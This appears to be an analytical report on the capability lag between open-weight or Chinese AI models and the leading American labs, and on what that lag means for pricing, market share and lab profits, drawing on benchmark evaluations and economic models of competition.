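| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics competition) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, unpublished (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
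| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model did worst, relative to GPT-5.5, on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so its evaluators are less likely to have picked ones that made the model look bad. They also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that they were running the model properly.

The lag was shorter for the next leading Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated this model, released on 16 June, level overall with OpenAI's six-month-old GPT-5.2, and level in cybersecurity with the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

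SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, also found a six-month lag, using a different method, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). It ran most of the tests itself and chose new ones for each period in the technology's history. For the current period, it averaged the results of tests in programming, web research and banking customer service. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 six months after its release, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

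The second figure depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the model to match. Cloutier and colleagues chose it because most experts date the current period from its release, but it never led the ECI. Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored about 3.5 points higher, and Kimi K2.6 had not reached that score. Measuring how long it takes to match one well-known model is reasonable, but it can give a shorter lag than measuring against the best model available at the time.

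Lambert (2026), who develops open models at the research institute Ai2, gives a similar figure in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. In February he put the lag at about six months and thought it would most likely stay between six and nine. He was surprised that it was not longer, given how much more the American labs can spend. In November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of limits on Chinese labs' access to chips.

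### One model, several lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the evaluator Arena's tests of building web pages. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 did better than Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

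Scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tests on that list concerned images or agents, and none covered cybersecurity, very long documents or difficult mathematics. The results therefore supported the claim that Kimi K3 was close to the leaders in coding, but not that it was as good overall.

A popular index by the firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third, between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which were 37 and 49 days old. That put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. But agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the index, and its makers set the weights by hand. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, between the scores of two OpenAI models from February and March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Drawing a smooth line through each country's best models avoids having to choose between neighbouring releases, and gives a lag of about six months.

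All these figures measure how long ago a leader had the follower's present level. An investor in a leading lab might prefer to know how long followers will take to reach the leader's level today, which can only be forecast. Scaling01 extended the trends to estimate when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations on 7 April. The overall Chinese trend suggested March 2027, 11 months later. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai suggested the end of December 2026, slightly under nine months after 7 April. These estimates are very uncertain, particularly because Mythos Preview had no official ECI score and scaling01 had to derive one from Anthropic's internal version of the index.

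Government evaluators then tested Kimi K3 on hacking, which Moonshot's list had left out. A joint assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target computer, while Kimi K3 did this with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators called these results preliminary because they had run only a few tests.

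The table brings the estimates together. The dates are those of the models or of the period covered.

| Source | Date | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General (ECI) | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General (ECI) | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Lambert | February 2026 | Best open-weight models | Expert judgement | About 6 |
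| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | April and June 2026 | Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 | Work by agents | 4.8 and 6 |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; cybersecurity | 6; 4 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI; Artificial Analysis | 4.4 to 5.3; 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

### Why the true lag may be longer

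Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than it improves its general ability. Closed labs can do this too, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do relatively worse on private tests and suggests that their developers train for the public ones more aggressively. For example, Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, with 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But when Epoch AI combined several cybersecurity tests, the same model was six to seven months behind.

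Training towards the tests doesn't explain every such difference. Some public tests are now so easy for good models that they can't show a gap. When two models both score 96% on a mathematics competition, one may still be much better at harder mathematics. The hacking challenges in CAISI's evaluation are public, yet they produced the largest difference.

Followers also seem to fall further behind on long tasks, where one mistake can ruin hours of work. Britain's AISI tested GLM-5.2 on short and long tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short exercises, the model matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks with many steps, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short exercises, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was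 seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI regards the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because it can't tell whether a model gets stuck for lack of a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of the plan.

Benchmarks may miss other things that matter at work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 in SemiAnalysis's own tests, but Cloutier and colleagues write that the firm's staff still prefer Fable. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to imperfect benchmarks.

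Finally, the leading labs have models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected organisations did, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, only in June. Counting from the employees' date would add three and a half months to the lag of any follower that matched Fable 5. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that is stronger than its public ones. The company measures how well its models predict text before any specialised training, and lower scores are better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates from OpenAI's chart that GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.78, the later GPT-6.2 Astra 0.76 and the internal model 0.73. On these estimates, the improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model is larger than the improvement between the two public models.

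This kind of delay isn't new. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for the Mythos generation. The delay also matters less for sales than for research, since customers can't buy an unreleased model but the lab can use it to develop the next one.

### Why it may be shorter

Evaluators may fail to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI didn't try to tune the open-weight models in this way and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Other organisations rent access to open-weight models from hosting companies, and a badly configured service can make a model look worse than it is.

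The governments' cybersecurity tests also compare followers with versions of the American models that most customers can't buy. The evaluators turned off some of the American models' safeguards so that the models wouldn't refuse to attack a system. That is the right choice for measuring danger, but a security firm using the public versions would meet more refusals, so the gap could be smaller for that firm.

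Most evaluators give each model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money, and the token limit can greatly affect the results. The Decoder reports that in a Lyptus Research study, GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens could handle hacking tasks that take a person about 3 hours. With ten million, it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. The same study put open-weight models 5.7 months behind. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a customer could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts help if the task is easy to check and the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

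On balance, the biases probably make the commonly quoted lag of three or four months too short. Epoch AI's own stricter test gives six months, and CAISI's two general evaluations give six and eight. The work customers give to agents is also more like the long tasks than the short ones. The lag of one or two months implied by developers' own results is the least reliable figure, because developers choose which tests to report.

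### Distances among the closed labs

Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were tied at about 174 points on the ECI in late November 2026, according to Parekh. The order had changed during the autumn. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points when Epoch AI first scored it, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164. By 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had tied GPT-6 Astra for first place.

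Models that tie overall have different strengths. Lee also calculated indexes by field. In mathematics GPT-6 Astra had 170 points, a record, but in software engineering it had 164 and Fable 5.1 had 167. The pattern persisted in the next generation. For SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the November models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. A top score also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard expected of its staff.

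Google's position is harder to state because it also released new models during the autumn. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, the same as Fable 5.1, whose score had risen two points since Lee's comparison. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Fable 5.1 came out after mid-July, so Google matched it within about three months of its release.

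The leaders then jumped to 174, which put Gemini 4 Argon 8 points behind, as large a gap as the one between open-weight and closed models in the spring. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year, this would be a lag of nearly seven months. But the leaders had passed Argon's score of 166 only between mid-July and September, two to four months before the end of November. Converting points to months using the long-run trend exaggerates the lag just after a jump. Google's position was probably better still, because by then it also had Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan and colleagues call an impressive but overrated improvement.

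Meta was two months behind the leaders in the spring, a shorter lag than any open-weight developer had at the time. Its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 points when it came out on 8 April, a level Anthropic and OpenAI had passed on 5 February. Muse Spark is closed, although Meta has a history of publishing weights. If Meta had released nothing better by late November, its lag would have grown to almost ten months.

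xAI's latest score in the May data was 147.4, for Grok 4, from July 2025. This was about the same as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. The score is too old to show where the company stands now. Scaling01 reports that SpaceX's AI division, OpenAI and Meta are all working on models with around 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3.

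## Why does a lead of a few months win most of the spending?

A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes can be far better at long tasks, and it often costs much less than employing the people who use it. Businesses therefore have good reason to pay for the best model even when one six months behind is much cheaper. But the leading labs' share of spending is larger than their models' share of the work, because their tokens cost several times as much as those of open-weight models.

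### Small differences on long tasks

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model must get every one of them right. If its mistakes are independent of each other, its chance of finishing is its success rate per step, multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

On a long task, a difference of one percentage point per step can make the better model nearly three times as likely to finish. On a six-step task, the same two models would succeed 94% and 89% of the time, and many users would hardly notice the difference.

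Agents tend to work on long tasks. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in October the accounts it classes as agents averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for accounts that behave like people. Agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025. So a small lead in reliability is probably worth more to customers now than when they mostly used chatbots.

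The calculation assumes that any mistake makes the task fail, but real agents run tests and correct some of their errors. If both models corrected half of their mistakes, they would in effect succeed at 99.5% and 99% of steps and finish 61% and 37% of the tasks. The better model would then be 1.7 times as likely to finish, instead of 2.8 times.

Nor does a higher success rate always justify a higher price. Suppose each attempt uses 10 million tokens and costs $7 with the better model and $1.30 with the weaker one. If software can check the result for free, the customer can simply keep trying, and the average cost of a finished task is:

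Better model: $7 / 0.366 ≈ $19

Weaker model: $1.30 / 0.133 ≈ $10

The weaker model is the better buy, even though it fails 87% of the time. But if an employee who costs $60 an hour has to spend ten minutes checking each attempt, every attempt costs $10 more:

Better model: $17 / 0.366 ≈ $46

Weaker model: $11.30 / 0.133 ≈ $85

The better model becomes the cheaper choice once checking each attempt costs more than about $1.94, or two minutes of that employee's time. Customers should therefore be more willing to pay for a small lead when the work has to be checked by people rather than by a computer.

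### The price of a model and the cost of labour

Most businesses spend very little on AI per employee. SemiAnalysis cites data from Ramp in which the median customer spends $136 a year per employee. The figure is about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and almost $90,000 at the 99th. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, or about $50 an hour, a half-price model would save the median business $68 per employee a year. A better model would be worth as much if it saved each employee an hour and a half a year.

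Expensive mistakes have the same effect. If a faulty software update costs a company $5,000, a model that lowers the chance of a faulty update from 1% to 0.8% is worth an extra $10 per update. That is more than the full $7 the better model cost per attempt in the example above.

The argument is weakest for the 1% of businesses that, by Kharazian's estimate, bring in most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A company that spends $90,000 per employee on AI would save $45,000 per employee if it paid half the price, which is enough to justify a lot of effort testing cheaper models.

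Customers may also prefer a leading lab for reasons other than its model. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analyst note from the financial data company PitchBook, describes xAI's Grok 4.5 as the best value on paper but a poor choice to build on, partly because xAI lacks the means to sell to large companies. If this is right, a follower could match the leaders' models and still win few of their customers.

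### Share of use and share of spending

Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models account for 19% of the tokens that businesses use but only 4% of what they spend on models. This looks like evidence that businesses try cheap models and save their serious work for expensive ones. But the difference in price is enough to explain it. A Chinese news report on Menlo's survey, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. For every million tokens that businesses use, they therefore spend:

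Open-weight models: 0.19 × $0.13 ≈ $0.025

Closed models: 0.81 × $0.70 ≈ $0.567

Open-weight share of spending: 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.567) ≈ 4%

At these prices, open-weight models would need 84% of all tokens to earn half of the revenue. Their share of revenue is small, but they may still be used on a very large scale. 观察者网 puts their use at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month.

Share of use and share of spending can move in opposite directions. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Use of open-weight models grew 22.5-fold, compared with 12.1-fold for closed models, but the average price of open-weight models fell to less than a third of what it had been. Spending on open-weight models therefore grew only about sevenfold, while the shares imply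 that spending on closed models grew about tenfold.

The contrast is sharper on services that let developers call many companies' models through one connection. On OpenRouter, open-weight models went from 31% of tokens at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, yet closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) reports that on a similar service for companies that run web applications, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but received less than 4% of spending. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that their share of tokens on that service had reached 56% by August. Customers of these services can change models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than the average business. Their choices may also be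 an early sign of what other businesses will do if changing models becomes as easy for them.

However, tokens are an imperfect measure of work. An agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, and OpenRouter found that input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October. Much of this input is text that the provider has cached, or stored temporarily. On average, an output token costs customers 28 times as much as a cached input token. A model can therefore have a large share of tokens without doing much work, for example if it processes the same long document a hundred times.

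### What buyers do when a new model comes out

New models don't always take users from competitors. If models differed only in quality, a better one would do so as soon as it appeared. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for this effect in daily data on 249 models sold through OpenRouter between January and April 2025. New models gained users fast, and their use levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, while use of OpenAI's, DeepSeek's and Meta's models showed no obvious change. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than the models Fradkin compared it with, but use of those models didn't visibly fall.

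Fradkin infers that models differ horizontally as well as vertically. Vertical differences, such as fewer errors at the same price, are ranked the same way by all customers. Horizontal differences lead some customers to prefer one model and some another, even at the same price. Horizontal differences would also help explain Raman and colleagues' finding that use on OpenRouter has spread across more developers.

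A model could be in high demand without a measured lead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming test when run without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Yet Claude was the most used model in two popular programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, with Gemini second. Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, it may have worked better with the tools, or programmers may have trusted the brand. Fradkin's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also cover only three months and end less than three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release.

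*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to December 2025 and added records of firms' use of models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Claude 4 Sonnet, like its predecessor, mostly replaced an older Claude model. But in August, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model that overtook Claude as programmers' most used model on OpenRouter. Its release didn't immediately reduce the use of other models, so much of its early growth seems to have come from new use.

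The same study finds that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Yet open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 45% in August 2025 and had fallen back to 25% by December. Such a large discount should have won them most of the market if buyers had regarded equal scores as equal quality. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index misses real differences, or that buyers value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or poorer support. Token prices may also exaggerate the saving, since executives at large companies told Wang and colleagues that the total costs of using open and closed models were converging.

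### How sensitive buyers are to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. It is hard to estimate for AI models because better models usually cost more, which can make high prices seem to attract customers. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimate an elasticity of −1.08 when they control for the model and the date, and −1.11 when they also control for lasting differences between hosts. At −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue.

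That is a modest response for buyers who could get the same model elsewhere. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, which may keep some customers from switching. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests, partly based on price, so part of the response doesn't come from customers' own decisions.

But the estimate doesn't measure how many Claude customers would move to Kimi or DeepSeek for a given discount, which matters more for the leaders. There is little evidence on this because closed models' prices rarely change. Weighted by use, they changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models.

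### Adding suppliers without replacing them

In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms with several models put over 90% of their use through just one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms experimenting rather than deliberately dividing work between models. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's closed models at the time, so the records miss firms that bought Claude or Gemini elsewhere, and a firm counted as using two models may have used only OpenAI's.

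Most large companies use several model families, according to a16z, but that count includes models they are only testing. Spending can still be concentrated, because a company with accounts at three labs can send nearly all its work to one. Even so, having an account with a second lab makes it easier to switch when a better or cheaper model appears.

Outright switching was rare in 2025. In a mid-2025 Menlo survey reported by BigDATAwire, 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous 12 months, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) concludes that companies usually add labs instead of replacing them.

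Market shares can change quickly even when customers are reluctant to switch. If a company keeps spending $100 with OpenAI and starts spending $200 with Anthropic, OpenAI's share of its budget falls from 100% to 33%, although the company hasn't moved any existing work. With business spending on AI growing more than fivefold in a year, the labs compete mainly for new work. A lab with a lead of a few months can win that work if the customer is choosing a model at the time, and the customer's reluctance to switch then helps the lab keep it.

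### When an older model is good enough

Many tasks don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues calculated the average intelligence score of the models that OpenRouter's customers used for each kind of task in late 2025. The average was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The best model available at the time scored above 0.7, but ninety per cent of all tokens were processed by models that scored about 0.6 or less.

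Buyers also don't always choose expensive models for work where mistakes are serious. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results, and only $0.16 for legal tasks. Most of these customers are software developers, so the prices are weak evidence about law firms, but they are a reason not to infer demand from the importance of a subject.

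Large companies also keep older models in use. In January 2026, 46% of the OpenAI customers surveyed by Wang and colleagues had the recent GPT-5.2 models in production, and many still used earlier ones because they "work well enough". By contrast, 75% of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production. Anthropic's sales therefore seem to have depended more on very recent models, which fits its strength in programming.

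For a time, buyers used falling prices to get better models. The median score of models used on OpenRouter, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price buyers paid stayed fairly steady. A journal version of the study, quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes this as firms upgrading instead of buying the same intelligence for less. In 2026, buyers took more of the gain as lower prices. OpenRouter's average price per million paid tokens fell by 84%, from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), OpenRouter attributes 33% of the fall to reusing cached text and 28% to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models.

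The leading labs can lose business even in programming. 观察者网 reports that Cursor, which once relied on Claude, has built on a Chinese open-weight model and trained it further for its own purposes. Only 10% of AI developers in Menlo's survey do such training so far, up from 6% in 2025, and nearly all of them rely on outside partners.

### Software that chooses the model

A company can use a cheap model for some of its work and an expensive one for the rest. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, a program estimates whether the answer is good enough, and only the doubtful cases go to a more expensive model. A router instead predicts from each request which model to use. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites a cascade called FrugalGPT that cut costs by up to 98% while matching the best model's quality. A router called RouteLLM saved 85% on a test of conversation and 45% on a test of general knowledge.

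Suppose a company now buys only closed models at $0.70 per million tokens, and a router sends 80% of its tokens to open-weight models at $0.13:

0.8 × $0.13 + 0.2 × $0.70 = $0.104 + $0.14 = $0.244

The company's bill falls by 65%. The closed lab still receives 57% of the smaller bill, but its revenue from this customer has fallen by 80%.

Savings of this size are harder to achieve with agents. The router's tests use short questions, but an agent may not reach the hard part of its task until the sixtieth step. If it changes models at that point, the new model has to read the whole history without the old one's cache. On OpenRouter, uncached input costs nearly eight times as much as cached input. Routing whole tasks instead of single steps avoids this cost but requires predicting accurately at the start how hard the task will be.

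Large software companies are building the choice of model into their products. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) describes a Google agent that picks a model for each job by quality and cost, and a small Microsoft model that routes requests. Google's agent currently chooses only between Gemini and Claude, so it moves work between leading labs rather than to followers. That could change without customers doing anything, and Patience argues that the company that chooses the model will own the customer relationship.

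### How much demand must need the best model

The leaders' share of spending depends on their share of use and on how much more they charge. If they handle a fraction f of all tokens and charge r times as much as other suppliers, then:

leaders' share of spending = fr / (fr + 1 − f)

In Menlo's data, r is 0.70 / 0.13, or about 5.4, if we treat all closed models as the leaders' and all others as open-weight. The table inverts the formula to give the share of tokens the leaders need for a given share of spending.

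| Leaders' share of spending | Tokens needed at twice the price | At 5.4 times | At ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 78% | 66% |
| 90% | 82% | 63% | 47% |
| 75% | 60% | 36% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 16% | 9% |

At present prices, the three leading firms could process a minority of tokens and still receive most of the spending. They need about 78% of tokens to keep their 95% share of spending, but only 16% to keep half of all spending.

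Much less than 78% of use appears to need the best model. On OpenRouter in late 2025, no more than about a tenth of tokens went through models close to the top score. Customers with large contracts may need the best model more often, but they are unlikely to need it for as much as 78% of their work. To keep 95% of spending, the leaders must therefore also win much of the work that a follower's model could do, including with their own cheaper models.

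Flagship models could take a smaller majority of spending even if customers used them only for work that needed them. Du classes models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens as flagships and those below $0.50 as economy models, so a flagship costs at least ten times as much as an economy model. If such work used 10% of tokens and flagships cost ten times as much as everything else, flagships would receive 53% of spending.

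Leaders continually need new work that requires the best model, because followers can soon do what only the leaders could do before. Total token use in Menlo's data grew about 13-fold in a year, or 3.6-fold every six months, so about 72% of present use is growth from the last six months. If followers were six months behind and took all the older use, while the leaders won all the new use, the leaders would have 72% of tokens and, at present prices, 93% of spending. If total use only doubled each year, they would have 29% of tokens and 69% of spending. These figures are only illustrations, because real customers don't leave as soon as a follower catches up, and much new use is more of the same tasks. But a six-month lead is clearly worth more in a market growing this fast than in a mature one.

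## Can the leaders keep their profits with followers months behind?

The leading labs can charge far more than it costs to run their models, even with followers four to eight months behind. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times the cost of serving its customers. Keeping that money as profit is harder because each lab has to spend much of it on its next model. In the third quarter, Anthropic made a small operating loss, while OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue.

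### Two sellers of the same thing

The simplest theory of competition predicts no profit. Suppose two labs sell identical models, and each spends $1 to process a million tokens and charges $2. Customers buy 100 million tokens a day, half from each lab, so each makes a $50 daily profit. If one lab cuts its price to $1.90, it gets every customer and its profit rises to $90. The other can then cut its price to $1.80, and each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches $1.

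The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this argument in 1883. Economists call the result the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to push the price down to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A price of $1 covers the cost of running the model but not of training it. A firm that foresaw this would never spend billions on a copy of another firm's model, so such a market would have room for only one seller.

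Real buyers react to prices much less sharply, even when they choose between hosts of the same open-weight model, as Demirer and colleagues found.

### Firms that choose how much to sell

Antoine Augustin Cournot had published a milder theory in 1838. In his model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles where customers will buy all of it. A firm that sells one more unit receives the price P, but the extra supply lowers the price of everything else it sells. It stops expanding when the net gain equals its marginal cost c, which gives:

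(P − c) / P = s / ε

Here s is the firm's market share as a fraction, and ε is the price elasticity of demand for the whole market, written as a positive number. With n firms of equal size, s is 1/n and the margin is 1/(n × ε).

| Number of equal firms | Margin at an elasticity of 1 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 13% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 3% |

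Firms with larger market shares have larger margins. At an elasticity of 2 and the shares of API spending that Menlo Ventures reports, Anthropic's margin would be about 28%, OpenAI's 16% and Google's 5%. The average margin, weighted by sales, would be about 20%, which is the HHI divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity.

These margins also have to pay for research. Three equal firms with a margin of 17% could spend no more than 17% of their revenue on training, staff and everything else that doesn't vary with sales without losing money. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on computing for research alone. For three equal firms to have a margin of 60%, the elasticity would have to be only 0.56. Either customers are much less sensitive to price than in the usual textbook example, or the labs' models differ enough that the labs can earn more than they would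 in Cournot's theory.

### Building capacity first

In Cournot's model, firms choose quantities, but most real firms post prices and let customers decide how much to buy. David Kreps and José Scheinkman proved in 1983 that if firms build capacity before they compete on price, the result is, under certain conditions, the same as Cournot's.

Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p dollars. Two firms each build capacity at $1 per unit, after which production is free. Cournot's theory predicts that each builds 3 units and that the price is $4. Neither firm can gain by changing its price. Each already sells everything it can make, so a lower price would bring in less money for the same 3 units. If a firm charged $4.50, it would sell only 2.5 units, and its revenue would fall from $12 to $11.25.

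Limited capacity protects the margin. If each firm had instead built 10 units, either could serve the whole market, so each would have a reason to undercut the other. The price would fall to zero and both would lose the $10 they had spent on capacity.

The proof also depends on which customers get the cheaper firm's units when it sells out. Kreps and Scheinkman assumed that the units go to the customers who value them most. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere found in 1986 that under most other assumptions, firms build more capacity and compete harder.

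Contracts for computing power fit this theory in part. Labs reserve capacity years ahead, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes much of its $475 billion in cloud commitments however little its customers use. But labs can also add capacity at short notice, though it is expensive. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许), a translation of a July discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, reports that Elon Musk's company rents computing power to Anthropic at three to four times the market price and can take it back at 90 days' notice.

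But a lab's capacity to serve customers is less fixed than its contracts suggest. In the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research. If the same chips can do both jobs, moving a quarter of the research computing to customers would double the computing available to serve them. Better software also gets more tokens out of each chip. A lab that wanted to undercut its rivals could therefore find the capacity, but its research would slow down.

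Contracts for computing support the leaders' margins only as long as customers want more computing than the labs have. If demand falls short, the contracts put those margins at risk, because a lab that has to pay for its chips anyway gains from any sale priced above the cost of running them, as in the example with 10 units each.

### Charging for a better model

The theories so far treat all models as the same. When one is better, the most its seller can charge is:

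leader's price = follower's price + extra value of the leader's model

Suppose a task done with the leader's model is worth $10 to a customer and the same task done with a follower's model is worth $7. The follower charges $1, so the customer gains $6. The leader can charge up to $4 before the customer prefers the follower. If the task costs the leader $0.60 to run, its margin at that price is 85%.

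The leader's maximum price depends on the follower's quality and price. If the follower's model improves until its work is worth $9, the leader's maximum price falls to $2 and its margin to 70%. If the follower instead halves its price to $0.50, the leader's maximum falls to $3.50. Either change lowers the maximum even if no customers leave. Patience argues that open-weight models can set prices in this way without winning market share.

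The extra value of the leader's model also differs from task to task. Someone who wants a routine email may gain $2.00 from the leader's model and $1.95 from the follower's, and would pay the leader only five cents more. A lab that charged one price for everything would lose either the customers with routine tasks or most of the profit on difficult work. It can avoid this by selling a range of models at different prices.

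Followers limit only the highest price a leader can charge. Suppose a second lab has a model as good as the leader's. Both could still charge $4, but if they compete as Bertrand described, they will cut the price to $0.60 even without followers. The four-to-eight-month lag between closed and open-weight models may therefore matter less than the gap between the leaders. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released the comparable GPT-6 Astra two days later.

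### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1.5 billion a month, after running costs, while it is ahead. It needs a lead of 6 / 1.5 = 4 months to pay for itself. The lab makes $3 billion in profit if the lead lasts six months, but loses $1.5 billion if it lasts three, unless enough customers stay after a rival catches up. If the model still earned $0.3 billion a month after that point, the lab would recover the remaining $1.5 billion in another five months.

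Price cuts lengthen the lead a lab needs to break even. Suppose the $1.5 billion in earnings is $2 billion in revenue minus $0.5 billion in running costs. If the lab cuts prices by 25% and usage stays the same, revenue falls to $1.5 billion, earnings fall to $1 billion and the break-even lead rises to six months. To keep earnings at $1.5 billion, usage would have to rise by 50%.

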